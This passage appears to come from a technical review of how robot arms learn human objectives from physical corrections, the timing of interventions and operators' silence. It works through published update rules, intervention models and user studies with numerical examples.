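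Computing Q for every possible push and every possible objective would take far too long while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore simplify the problem in three ways. They use hindsight optimization, which separates learning the objective from planning the motion. They keep a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief. And they compare whole paths instead of single actions:

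P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ · ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and the squared distance between the robot's planned path and the corrected path represents the person's effort. A path is a probable correction if it scores well on the person's objective and stays fairly close to the robot's plan.

To get an actual probability, one has to divide by the total over every path the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate this total using only the robot's planned path. The logarithm of the probability then becomes

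θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ · ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²

The effort term is the same for every θ, so it has no influence on which weights fit best. The other term grows without limit as the weights grow, so something has to hold them back. A Gaussian prior does this by making weights far from the robot's current estimate improbable. If its variance is α, the best new weights are those that maximise

θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − old θ‖² / 2α

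Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot raises a feature's weight if the feature's value is higher along the intended path than along the planned one, and lowers the weight if the value is lower.

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug past a seated person. One feature measures how low the mug stays, and the other how far it stays from the person. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and α is 0.5. The person presses the arm down and also moves it slightly away from their body. Along the intended path, the first feature is 0.6 higher than planned and the second is 0.2 higher:

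- lowness: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4
- distance from the person: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The robot replans at once with the weights (0.4, 0.6), so it carries the mug lower for the rest of the way and gives the person a little more room. It plans the new path from the original starting point, even though it is already partway along. If it planned from wherever the person was holding the arm, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel where the new path ran or whether to push again.

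The robot performed only slightly worse with the simplifications in a simulation small enough for the fuller calculation. The robot had to learn whether the person wanted a cup carried close to the table. Losey and colleagues measured *regret*, the amount by which the robot's motion fell short of the best motion for the person's objective. When the simulated person behaved as the observation model assumes, normalised regret was 0.55 with a full belief and 0.62 with the simple update.

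They then tested the method on ten people at Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds but new to the robot, a Kinova arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup and made one mistake per task, either tilting the cup, holding it too high, or passing over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control alone. The experimenters chose the correct objective and showed participants the path it produced. The robot moved for 15 seconds in each trial.

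People pushed with less total force and for less time when the robot learned, and its motion came closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales where higher is better, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 5.1 for how little effort it took, compared with 1.7 and 1.25 for impedance control. But they did not find the learning robot more predictable. One person said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode, and then do things correctly".

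These differences are large, but impedance control was an easy baseline to beat because it cannot learn. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so the robot never had to infer which weight a push was meant to correct.

### Which change did the person mean?

With two or more unknown weights, the update rule treats every difference between the intended and planned paths as deliberate. In the mug example, the person may have wanted only to lower it. Because the arm has many joints, it is hard to press down on it without also moving it sideways or tilting what it holds. Five pushes like the one above would raise the weight on distance from 0.5 to 1.0, and the person would then have to pull the arm back towards themselves to undo this.

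Losey and colleagues propose an alternative in which the robot assumes that each push is about one feature. If the person wants to change only weight i, an ideal push would change the features in the same direction as a small change in that weight would. Call this direction J_i. Real pushes are less exact, so the model is again a noisy one:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

ΔΦ is the change in features that the push produces. Computing J_i takes too long, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The most probable candidate is then the feature that changed most, and the robot updates only that feature's weight. This only makes sense if the features have comparable scales.

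In the example, lowness changed by 0.6 and distance by 0.2, so the robot updates only the weight on lowness. The new weights are (0.4, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.6). This update treats the push as certainly about lowness, but under the robot's own model the probability of that is only about 60%, if both features were equally probable beforehand and each J_i has length one.

The rule loses information if the person meant both changes. The weight on distance stays at 0.5, so the person has to give another push in which distance changes most. The rule does worse when the accidental change is the larger one. Suppose the person wants the mug lower, but the push raises lowness by 0.3 and distance by 0.4. Updating every feature gives weights of (0.25, 0.7), which is partly right. Updating one feature gives (0.1, 0.7), so the robot learns nothing about height and the wrong thing about distance.

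In simulation, the two rules performed identically when the person pushed perfectly. Losey and colleagues then simulated a person who pushed imprecisely and tended to pull the arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one.

A second user study had more complicated results. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, pushed a robot arm to correct it as it carried a cup across a table. In one task, the arm's only error was holding the cup too high, while in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person did both tasks with both rules. The experimenters explained how the robot would interpret the pushes but not how to push.

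When both features were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, the weights did not differ significantly overall. The one-feature rule preserved the angle's weight, which had been right from the start, but did significantly worse on the height, which people were trying to fix.

The rule assumes one change at a time but did best when people wanted two, which is nearly the opposite of what the arithmetic for a single push suggests. This is probably because the robot updates continually as people push, so they can correct the height and then the angle, while the rule keeps each correction from interfering with the other. The result for height may have been poorer because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the wrong weight, but the study did not test this. Losey and colleagues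 suggest only that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task gets more complex.

The one-feature rule also moved weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks, and participants said they had to undo fewer mistakes. But it did not significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed, and there was no overall difference in how well the robot carried out the motion. The robot in these experiments had only two or three features to learn about, all easy to explain. Neither rule lets a robot learn about a feature missing from its list, a problem covered in a later section.

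Choosing the largest change fails altogether when a push cannot separate two features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives an example in which a robot must stay away from a laptop that has a harmless cup next to it. Any push that moves the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup. None of the four learning models tested could infer from corrections to the robot's motion that only the laptop mattered.

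One proposal is to let the person correct the robot by moving objects instead of changing its motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving only the laptop makes it acceptable, neither the cup nor the shape of the robot's path can explain the change. With this information, one of the four models learned to avoid the laptop specifically. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth could not connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so we don't yet know whether other people would find this a natural way to correct a robot.

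People can also say what they mean. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the push with a spoken remark such as "Stay far from the cones!" One language model picks out the features the remark concerns, and a second proposes how much to change each weight and how confident it is. For each feature i, the update is

new θ_i = old θ_i + (σ_i² · ΔΦ_i + μ_i) / (Λ_i · σ_i² + 1)

Here μ_i is the change proposed from the words, σ_i² is the uncertainty about that proposal, and Λ_i sets how strongly the update preserves the old weight. Λ_i is large for features the remark doesn't concern. If the words show which features matter but not how much, σ_i² is very large and the change reduces to ΔΦ_i / Λ_i. In the mug example, let 1/Λ_i be 0.5 for each feature the person mentions and almost zero for the rest. "Lower" then gives (0.4, 0.5), the same result as the one-feature rule, and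 "lower, and further from me" gives (0.4, 0.6), the same result as updating everything.

Using words to select which features to update gave only part of the benefit. In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pushes alone, 0.30 when words served only to select the features, and 0.08 with the full method. In a simulated arm task, selecting the features made almost no difference (0.102 and 0.100), while the full method reduced the error to 0.044.

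Abi Nader and colleagues also had 15 non-expert users teach a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. The full method learned more accurate weights than corrections alone (p = 0.040) or words alone (p = 0.015), even though the words-only version gave its language model a description of what the physical correction had changed. Participants ranked the full method highest but did not find it significantly easier to use. Processing each remark took several seconds, a delay that could matter when the arm is about to hit something.

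### Corrections that belong together

Both update rules treat each push as separate evidence about the objective, just as the joystick models treat each input. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag on the dry side, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side distorts the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second will conclude that the person doesn't much mind a distorted bag.

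A robot that waits until the person has finished and looks only at the final path avoids this mistake, but it cannot improve during the task. The final path may also be a poor guide to what the person wants, because they can push only one arm at a time and may never get every part of the path right.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K pushes so far:

D(θ) = Σ d^(K−i) · R(ξ_i; θ) − γ · Σ ‖push_i‖²

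R(ξ_i; θ) is the reward of the path as it stands after push i, d reduces the influence of earlier paths, and γ sets the cost of effort. The intermediate paths count because a person would not crush the bag just to save themselves a push. The probability of the sequence under an objective is approximately

exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

where D*(θ) is the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under that objective. The robot therefore judges the person against what was possible with one arm at a time. It doesn't hold a temporary distortion against them if every good way of moving the bag involves one.

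Suppose a person gains 2 points for each step that ends with the bag on the dry side, loses 0.5 for each push and, if they care about the bag, loses 1 for each step that ends with it distorted. The first push brings the bag to the dry side but stretches it, and the second restores its shape. With d = 1, someone who cares scores (2 − 1) + 2 − 1 = 2, and no other sequence does better if each push either moves an arm fully or not at all. Someone who doesn't care scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, but could have scored 3.5 by leaving out the second push, which is wasted effort for them. The two pushes are therefore exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable if the person cares about the bag.

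Finding D* is the difficult part, because it means searching over when to push as well as how. Li and colleagues do this search in advance for each candidate objective, which is practical when there are only a few.

They tested the method first with 15 people who corrected simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, looking at the final path worked about as well as scoring the sequence. With two robots that had to keep formation, it did much worse. Nine other people then corrected two real arms carrying a grocery bag, in five trials each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates, so guessing would succeed a third of the time:

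| Method | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| Scoring the whole sequence | 82% |
| Looking only at the final path | 53% |
| Treating each push separately | 31% |

Treating the pushes separately was no better than guessing. In many cases, the correct objective was the most probable at first but not after more pushes arrived. However, the task was built so that no single push could be right, and separate treatment may do little harm where one push is enough. Li and colleagues also did not test the one-feature rule, which might have filtered out some of the distortion.

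### Three readings of the same push

The methods so far differ in how much they let a robot infer from a push. The account of Jeon and colleagues helps to explain why. They treat a person's behaviour as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to some motion of the robot. The same choice supports different conclusions depending on what else the person could have chosen.

Suppose a robot plans to carry a mug 40 centimetres above a table, and a person's push lowers the planned path to 30 centimetres. The person has a preferred height, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the path's distance from it.

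If the push is a *demonstration*, the person was choosing among all possible paths. They picked 30 centimetres, so 30 is what they want.

If the robot treats the correction as a *preference* for the new path over the old one, it compares only those two paths. It can infer that the person likes a height of 30 better than 40, which is true of anyone whose preferred height is below 35.

The push may also be the *best affordable change* to the robot's plan. The options are then all the paths that a push could produce, and larger changes cost more effort, as in the observation model of Losey and colleagues. If the person wants a height h* and pushes the mug to a height h, they minimise

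(h − h*)² + λ · (40 − h)²

The best h is (h* + 40λ) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, it lies halfway between the robot's height, 40, and the preferred height, h*, so someone who pushes the mug down to 30 wants it at 20. With λ = 0, pushing carries no penalty, so the preferred height is 30 again.

| Reading | The person's options | Preferred height |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every possible path | 30 cm |
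| Preference | the old path and the new one | anything below 35 cm |
| Best affordable change (λ = 1) | every path a push could produce, at a cost | 20 cm |

Under the noisily rational model, these answers become the most probable values instead of strict conclusions. But a robot that treats the push as a demonstration still stops at 30 centimetres, while one that allows for the person's effort continues down to 20. A later section describes experiments on whether people really stop short to save effort.

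The update rule of Losey and colleagues combines parts of two of these readings. It starts by assuming that the person made the best change they could for a reasonable effort, but after the approximation the robot compares the intended path only with its own plan, and the effort term drops out. The resulting rule treats the correction much like a preference for the new path, with α setting how far the weights move in that direction. The robot changes the weights by a moderate amount and replans, without extrapolating from 30 centimetres to 20. If the mug is still too high, the person has to push again. Mistakes about effort therefore do less harm, but the person may need to make more pushes.

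A preference is the weakest evidence of the three. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, preferring a new path rules out every set of weights that would favour the old one. Jeon and colleagues picture this as a flat cut through the space of possible weights. In their example, a robot arm must balance efficiency against its distance from a table and a person. One improved path ruled out objectives that gave up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table. But the remaining objectives still produced bad paths in a new setting, and the robot needed another comparison to resolve the remaining uncertainty. The example is an illustration with an objective they chose, not a user study.

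The set of options also determines whether the robot can learn about the goal. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. A demonstration that avoids the rug and reaches the goal is evidence about both, because the person could have shown a path that ended elsewhere. A correction is evidence only about the rug, because it bends a path whose ends are fixed, so every option finishes in the same place.

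In the example with the cup and the bowl, suppose the arm is heading for the bowl on the right and the operator pushes it left. If every option ends at the bowl, the robot can only conclude that the operator wants a different route there. It can consider the cup as the goal only if some options end at the cup. Li and colleagues allow for this by making the destination one of the features. In the simplest version of their method, a push changes one of the robot's actions and the later actions stay the same, so the rest of the path shifts, including its end.

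*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* shows that real corrections can carry much information about goals. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. The people could pause the arm and give it a new path from that point, and the end of this path was not fixed. Wang and Fitzgerald treated each correction as a preference for the new path over the rest of the robot's plan, without assuming that the new path was the best possible. They trained a neural network to score robot motion for each candidate goal, and tested whether the preferences fit the right goal according to these scores.

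Comparing the average value of each whole path gave an inferred distribution over goals that differed from the target by 0.70 on average, where zero is a perfect match. Dividing both paths into 30 steps and comparing them step by step reduced the difference to 0.07. A simple weighted sum of features did far worse than the neural network in both cases, at 1.70 and 1.57. The update rules above also rely on weighted sums, so they may have the same weakness, although the features here described progress towards a goal rather than preferences about the motion. The network learned from examples with known goals, so the result does not show that a robot could infer goals this well without such training.

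*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a method that uses a different set of options, comparing the person's path with many slightly altered versions of it. The robot learns a reward that scores the person's path above these altered versions, whether the path came from a demonstration, a correction or a stated preference. This is a stronger assumption than assuming the new path beats the old one, but weaker than assuming it beats every possible path. People can also mix kinds of feedback, because the robot uses one learning rule for all of them.

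## What do the timing of a correction, and its absence, reveal?

The methods in the previous section learn only when a person touches the robot arm. If a worker watches the arm for a minute and pushes it once, these methods use the push and discard the rest of the minute. But the worker chose when to push, and chose not to push at every earlier moment, and both choices depend on what the worker wants.

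*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into a learning method. The method assumes that a supervisor leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. Each takeover divides the recording into three parts. The robot's early driving was good enough, its last stretch before the takeover was bad, and the supervisor's driving shows what to do instead. The robot learns a cost function that stays below a threshold in the first part, rises above it in the second, and gives the supervisor's actions the lowest cost in the third.

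They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn to take a sharp right turn. They compared their method with HG-DAgger, which imitates only what the supervisor does during takeovers. HG-DAgger needed less human driving before the car reliably avoided the walls (223 samples against 311). But the car weaved because it had learned mostly from jerky recoveries, and its steering ended up about 60% jerkier than that of the car that had also learned from the times when the supervisor didn't intervene.

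Silence in this method means that the robot's behaviour is good enough, but not necessarily the best. Suppose the robot from the previous section carries a mug 40 centimetres above a table, and the person's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance, in centimetres, from their preferred height. If the person steps in only when the dissatisfaction exceeds 25, the robot can infer from silence that they prefer a height between 35 and 45 centimetres, and more silence doesn't narrow that range. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot could in principle learn to stay within such limits from an emergency-stop button alone. However, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that robots trained only to avoid interventions do worse when the interventions carry less information.

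A sharp limit is unrealistic because real supervisors hesitate, look away and tolerate some unwanted motion. If the robot assumed that an operator who wants the cup always takes over the moment the arm turns towards the bowl, it would rule out the cup after a single instant without a correction. The robot therefore needs a probability that the person steps in. An observation model that supplies this probability is called an *intervention model*.

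### The chance that someone steps in

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) introduces its intervention model with the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Most people would step in because they would expect the robot to knock the jar over. If the jar were plastic, fewer would step in. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how much worse that would be than what they would do themselves.

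Suppose the person has an action a in mind, the one they would take if they took over. The model gives the probability that they do so as

P(step in | a, x) = Φ(Q(x, a) − E[Q(x, a′)] − c)

Q is the value of an action in state x. The middle term is its average over the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0.02 at −2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.98 at 2). Statisticians call this a *probit* model. The constant c is the burden of stepping in, so people intervene when their own action looks better than the robot's by clearly more than c.

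The robot doesn't know which action the person has in mind, so it averages over all of them, using the noisily rational model for π(a | x), the probability of each:

P(step in | x) = Σ π(a | x) · P(step in | a, x)

A person's expectations about the robot are their *mental model* of it. Korkmaz and Bıyık use the action the person expects rather than the robot's actual one because a supervisor has to decide whether to intervene before the robot moves, and the robot can't announce every small movement and wait for approval.

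MILE uses this model to improve a robot's skill at one task, but it also works for inferring goals if each goal gets its own values. Suppose the arm is heading right, for the bowl, and the operator knows it. With the costs used earlier for steering, an operator who wants the cup rates a move to the left 1.39 above a move to the right. That operator has "left" in mind with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2. Let c be 1.68, and let the noise in the decision have a standard deviation of 0.86, so that the number inside Φ is divided by 0.86. (Korkmaz and Bıyık also adjust both settings for each task.) The chance of stepping in during one second is then

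- if the operator wants the cup: 0.8 × Φ(−0.34) + 0.2 × Φ(−1.95) = 0.30
- if the operator wants the bowl: 0.8 × Φ(−1.95) + 0.2 × Φ(−3.57) = 0.02

An operator who wants the bowl has almost nothing to gain, since the robot is already doing what they would do.

These numbers depend heavily on the mental model. If the operator can't tell where the arm is going and thinks left and right equally likely, the chance of stepping in is 0.10 for either goal, and silence carries no information. If the operator wrongly believes that the arm is heading for the cup, the two chances swap. Someone who wants the cup then lets the arm approach the bowl, and the robot takes their silence as evidence that they want the bowl. MILE learns an estimate of the mental model from data but assumes that the person predicts the robot accurately, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation.

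### When stepping in costs nothing

Varying c while keeping everything else fixed shows how the effort of intervening changes the meaning of silence:

| Cost c | Chance per second, cup wanted | Chance per second, bowl wanted | Belief in the bowl after 3 silent seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.52 |
| 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| far below 0 | 1 | 1 | no silence occurs |

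When stepping in is a lot of trouble, operators rarely do it, so their silence is weak evidence that they are satisfied. Silence becomes stronger evidence as stepping in gets easier, because a dissatisfied operator would probably have acted. At c = 0, the operator still leaves a satisfactory robot alone more than half the time. Φ approaches 1 for every action only when c falls well below zero, meaning that the person would rather steer than watch. The probability that the operator steps in with action a is then π(a | x), which is the noisily rational model of steering.

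Continuous co-control is therefore the limiting case of correction in which intervening takes no effort. Because the operator is always acting, the robot learns nothing from the fact that they act, and all the evidence about what they want is in the direction of their input.

Spencer and colleagues found the same limit in their own model. In simulation, they lowered the threshold at which the supervisor takes over. If the threshold is low enough, the supervisor is always in control and the robot is back to copying demonstrations, while a high enough threshold means the supervisor never intervenes and the robot learns nothing. The robot learned best from a supervisor between these extremes. A supervisor who took over too readily kept it from making mistakes that would have been worth correcting.

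### A shortcut in the formula

Once the person has stepped in, the robot also needs the probability of what they did. Korkmaz and Bıyık multiply the probability of the action, π(a | x), by the overall chance of stepping in. This is a simplification. Under their own model, the chance of stepping in depends on the action the person has in mind, so the exact joint probability is

P(a, step in | x) = π(a | x) · P(step in | a, x)

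The difference matters most when the push agrees with what the robot is doing. Suppose the arm is moving right, towards the bowl, and the operator pushes it further right. The shortcut gives this push a probability of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 if they want the cup and 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 if they want the bowl. A push towards the bowl then favours the cup by almost four to one, only because people who want the bowl rarely intervene. The exact version gives about 0.005 and 0.020, or four to one for the bowl, which makes far more sense.

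For a push to the left, though, the exact version overstates the evidence for the cup. It gives odds of more than 8,000 to one, because an operator who wants the bowl would have to make the effort of taking over only to make things worse. The formula treats operators as comparing the two actions by their true values, but people who push the wrong way presumably believe at that moment that they are helping. The shortcut gives odds of 60 to one. It looks acceptable for pushes against the robot's motion but wrong for pushes along with it.

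### Learning from the uninterrupted stretches

To train a robot with this model, Korkmaz and Bıyık record what the robot did, whether the person took over, and what the person did then. They fit two neural networks to these records at once, one to predict what the person would do and the other to predict what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks until the formula reproduces the timing of the takeovers and the first network reproduces the person's actions. Afterwards the robot uses the first network as its policy.

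Under the noisily rational model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. In the example, left was better than right by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39. A network that predicts what the person would do therefore gives the differences in value that Φ requires, so the method doesn't need to estimate value separately.

In simulation, they compared MILE with five other methods on a lunar-landing game and three robot-arm tasks. Two of these methods, IWR and Sirius, also use the uninterrupted stretches, but they imitate the robot's own actions there, with various weights. MILE infers only that the robot's action wasn't bad enough to be worth the effort of a takeover. After one round of 15 attempts, with the person in control less than 30% of the time, MILE was best or tied for best on all four tasks. On two arm tasks with repeated rounds, it matched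 the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it, while the other methods mostly fell short.

The simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula, so these results show how much a correct intervention model helps, but not whether MILE's model is correct. A test on a real arm with a human supervisor is more persuasive. The arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, with little room for error, and its initial policy could not do the task. With a person supervising three attempts per round, it reached 80% success after four rounds. The other imitation methods, using the same interface, improved little.

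Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested whether the model predicts when people step in. Ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same task and took over whenever they liked, about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted these takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no takeover. Both are weak baselines, because the rule uses no information about the situation and the network had little data to learn from.

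The formula also depends only on the present moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that people may wait for the robot to fail in a way they can still repair. *Q-OIL* found that people step in when progress stalls. This is evidence against any model that considers only the present moment, because a stall takes several seconds to see.

### What three silent seconds are worth

In the example, the arm is heading for the bowl, and the operator steps in with a chance of 0.30 per second if they want the cup and 0.02 if they want the bowl. Three seconds pass without a push. The probability of this is

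- if the operator wants the cup: 0.70³ = 0.343
- if the operator wants the bowl: 0.98³ = 0.941

After three silent seconds, the robot's belief that the person wants the bowl therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.941 / (0.941 + 0.343) = 0.73. After ten silent seconds, it would be 0.97. In continuous co-control, the same three seconds left the belief at 0.50.

In the fourth second the operator pushes left. Using the shortcut, with direction probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the robot multiplies again:

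- cup: 0.343 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0823
- bowl: 0.941 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0038

The belief in the cup is now 0.96. A model that used only the direction of the push would have given 0.80. Most of the evidence comes from the operator pushing at all, which multiplies the odds on the cup by 15. The direction multiplies them by 4, and the earlier silence divides them by about 2.7.

Silence always favours the goal the robot is already pursuing. If the arm had set off towards the cup, the same three seconds of silence would have raised the belief in the cup to 0.73. A robot that guessed its direction will tend to become more confident in the guess as long as nobody objects. This resembles the feedback loop in steering, but here the inference is legitimate, provided someone is there to object.

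Suppose there is an even chance that the operator isn't watching at all. An operator who isn't watching stays silent whatever the robot does, so the probability of three silent seconds becomes

- cup: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.67
- bowl: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.941 = 0.97

and the belief in the bowl rises only to 0.59. Waiting longer hardly helps. The belief peaks at 0.64 after about ten seconds and then slips back, because by then the silence mainly suggests that nobody is watching. The probability of that goes from 0.50 at the start to 0.61 after three seconds and 0.70 after ten.

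If the operator pushes left in the fourth second, the belief in the cup is 0.96 again. Only a person who is watching can push, so the push shows that the operator is paying attention, and the earlier silence counts fully as evidence again. This assumes that the operator was either watching throughout or not at all. Someone who has just looked up from a phone would push at once, and their earlier silence should not count as evidence. The belief in the cup would then be 0.98.

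Reaction time also weakens the evidence from silence. If people need a second to notice where the arm is going and move a hand, the first silent second is equally likely for either goal. Only two of the three seconds then count, and the robot's belief that the goal is the bowl is 0.66 instead of 0.73. Spencer and colleagues faced the same issue when deciding how much of the robot's driving before a takeover to label as bad. They chose the last 15 steps, about three metres, mainly because the car plans that far ahead and so commits to a mistake well before making it. The supervisor's reaction time was much shorter than those 15 steps.

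A designer must also scale the correction rates to the controller's update rate. For an arm that updates its belief 50 times a second, a 0.30 chance of correction per second becomes about 0.007 per update. If the arm used 0.30 at every update, a fifth of a second without a correction would raise the probability it assigns to the bowl to 97%.

### Does silence mean approval?

All of this assumes that satisfied operators make fewer corrections than dissatisfied ones. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They had 26 volunteers watch videos of the computer game Pac-Man and press one button for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, the volunteers pressed neither button for 30% of the moves. The researchers then gave the judgements to a learning program and varied how it interpreted the moves that the volunteers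 had not judged.

The program learned better when it treated silence as "good", even with volunteers who had been told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. People may have a habit of keeping quiet when things go well, one that instructions don't easily override. Telling volunteers that silence would count as approval made their judgements less useful.

But some of the benefit of reading silence as approval came from the quality of the moves, as Cederborg and colleagues point out. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, and a program that labelled every move "good", without consulting any human, learned significantly better than one that labelled every move "bad". The same problem arises with a robot that is usually right, since most of what it does without correction will be satisfactory whether or not anyone approved it. The volunteers also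 had a button for praise. An operator who can only correct can express approval only by doing nothing, so silence should be a better sign of approval than it was in the game.

### Timing in 3,585 real corrections

The rates of 0.30 and 0.02 are invented. Wang and colleagues estimated such rates from data and asked whether they help a robot find the goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments that produced the data. A robot arm put blocks of four shapes into holes, with four coloured holes for each shape. In a one-hour session, each participant supervised 64 attempts and could grab the gripper and move it at any time. The experimenters had planned some motions to end slightly off target or at the wrong colour. They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that each success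 earned a bonus, but the robot followed a script. The 120 participants produced 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, and the analysis uses only the first correction in each episode.

Wang and colleagues first trained a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to predict when people intervene. Its inputs are seven features of the robot's motion relative to a given goal. They include how directly the gripper is moving towards the goal, how closely it follows a natural-looking path, how steady its direction is, how early an observer could tell where it is going, and how far it still has to go. Another feature, the one a noisily rational model would use, compares the efficiency of the whole path from one moment to the next. For each moment, the network gives the probability that a correction has begun by then.

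As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the seventh feature, efficiency, alone. The full model predicted corrections better, especially when the data included later ones, and its estimate of the number of corrections was closer to the true number. Efficiency still mattered, since removing it from the full model made the predictions worse for all but the earliest set of corrections. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to how far the robot has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect, although a network can also do better without a feature because that feature interfered with training.

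The second step was to infer the goal, and here they compared three models. The first uses only the time of the correction, t:

P(g | t) ∝ P(t | g, robot's path)

A goal becomes more probable if someone with that goal would have stepped in at about this moment. The second model uses only place. When the correction begins, it takes the position where the person grabs the gripper and the initial velocity, predicts from these where they will let go, and compares that point with each candidate goal. The third combines the two:

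P(g | t, place) ∝ P(t | g, robot's path)^0.8 · P(place | g)^0.2

Ordinary Bayesian updating would set both exponents to 1. The smaller exponents make the robot more cautious, especially about place. In the cup-and-bowl example, if we use the direction of the push as a substitute for place, the belief in the cup after the push would be 0.84 instead of 0.96. Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they gave the smallest error in a trial with corrections from the first 80% of the motion, so results on that set may slightly overstate the combined model's accuracy.

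The candidates were points one centimetre apart on an area of 40 by 60 centimetres, about 2,400 in all, so the robot had to find a position and not just pick a hole. The results depended on how late the corrections came:

| Corrections included | Evidence about place | Does adding time help? |
|---|---|---|
| within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion | start of the correction | yes, better than time or place alone |
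| all, including the latest | start of the correction | no, worse than place alone |
| any of these sets | where the person let go | no better than place alone |

The timing of a correction helps when the robot has little other evidence of the person's goal. By the end of the motion, the gripper is close to the board, so where a person grabs the gripper already indicates the goal, and where they let go indicates it almost perfectly. Timing could let a robot start helping in the right direction as soon as it detects a hand, without waiting for the person to finish.

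This is less useful when people rarely step in early, and in this experiment they often waited until the end. Corrections earlier than the sets in the table made up only 6.5% of the data. A constant 0.30 chance of correction per second would be quite wrong for operators who wait. If someone who wants the cup has only a 0.05 chance per second of correcting the arm while it is still far from the bowl, three silent seconds raise the belief in the bowl from 0.50 to 0.52. An intervention model for these operators should give silence little weight at first and more as the robot nears the point where it would have to commit.

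The study inferred goals only in episodes with a correction, so it tested what the timing of a correction reveals, but not what a robot could learn from a whole episode without one. It also split the recordings at random by episode instead of by person, so the model was probably tested on people whose other corrections were in its training data. The model might infer goals less accurately for a new operator with different habits.

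### Moving in order to find out

An operator who steers gives the robot new evidence all the time. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* uses this to justify a robot that never moves just to learn the goal. An operator who only watches may give no evidence for a minute, and one who is busy with something else may give none at all. The robot may then have to provoke a response.

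Suppose the arm starts farther back and moves straight ahead between the cup and the bowl, the action hindsight optimization selects at a belief of 0.50. The operator can't tell which object it is heading for, so they are equally likely to step in whichever one they want, and the robot learns nothing from their silence. If the arm instead turns openly towards the bowl, an attentive operator who wants the cup has a 66% chance of pushing it within three seconds, and one who wants the bowl has a 6% chance. The robot then learns something whether or not the operator pushes, but the arm has to come back about half the time.

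Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give a general method for choosing such actions. The robot maximises

H(b now) − H(b next) + λ · (progress on the task)

where H is the entropy of its belief and λ sets how much ordinary progress counts. In the cup-and-bowl example, the entropy is 1 at the start, 0.84 after three silent seconds and 0.26 after the push. The robot predicts how a person would respond to each possible action under each hypothesis, and prefers actions to which the responses would differ.

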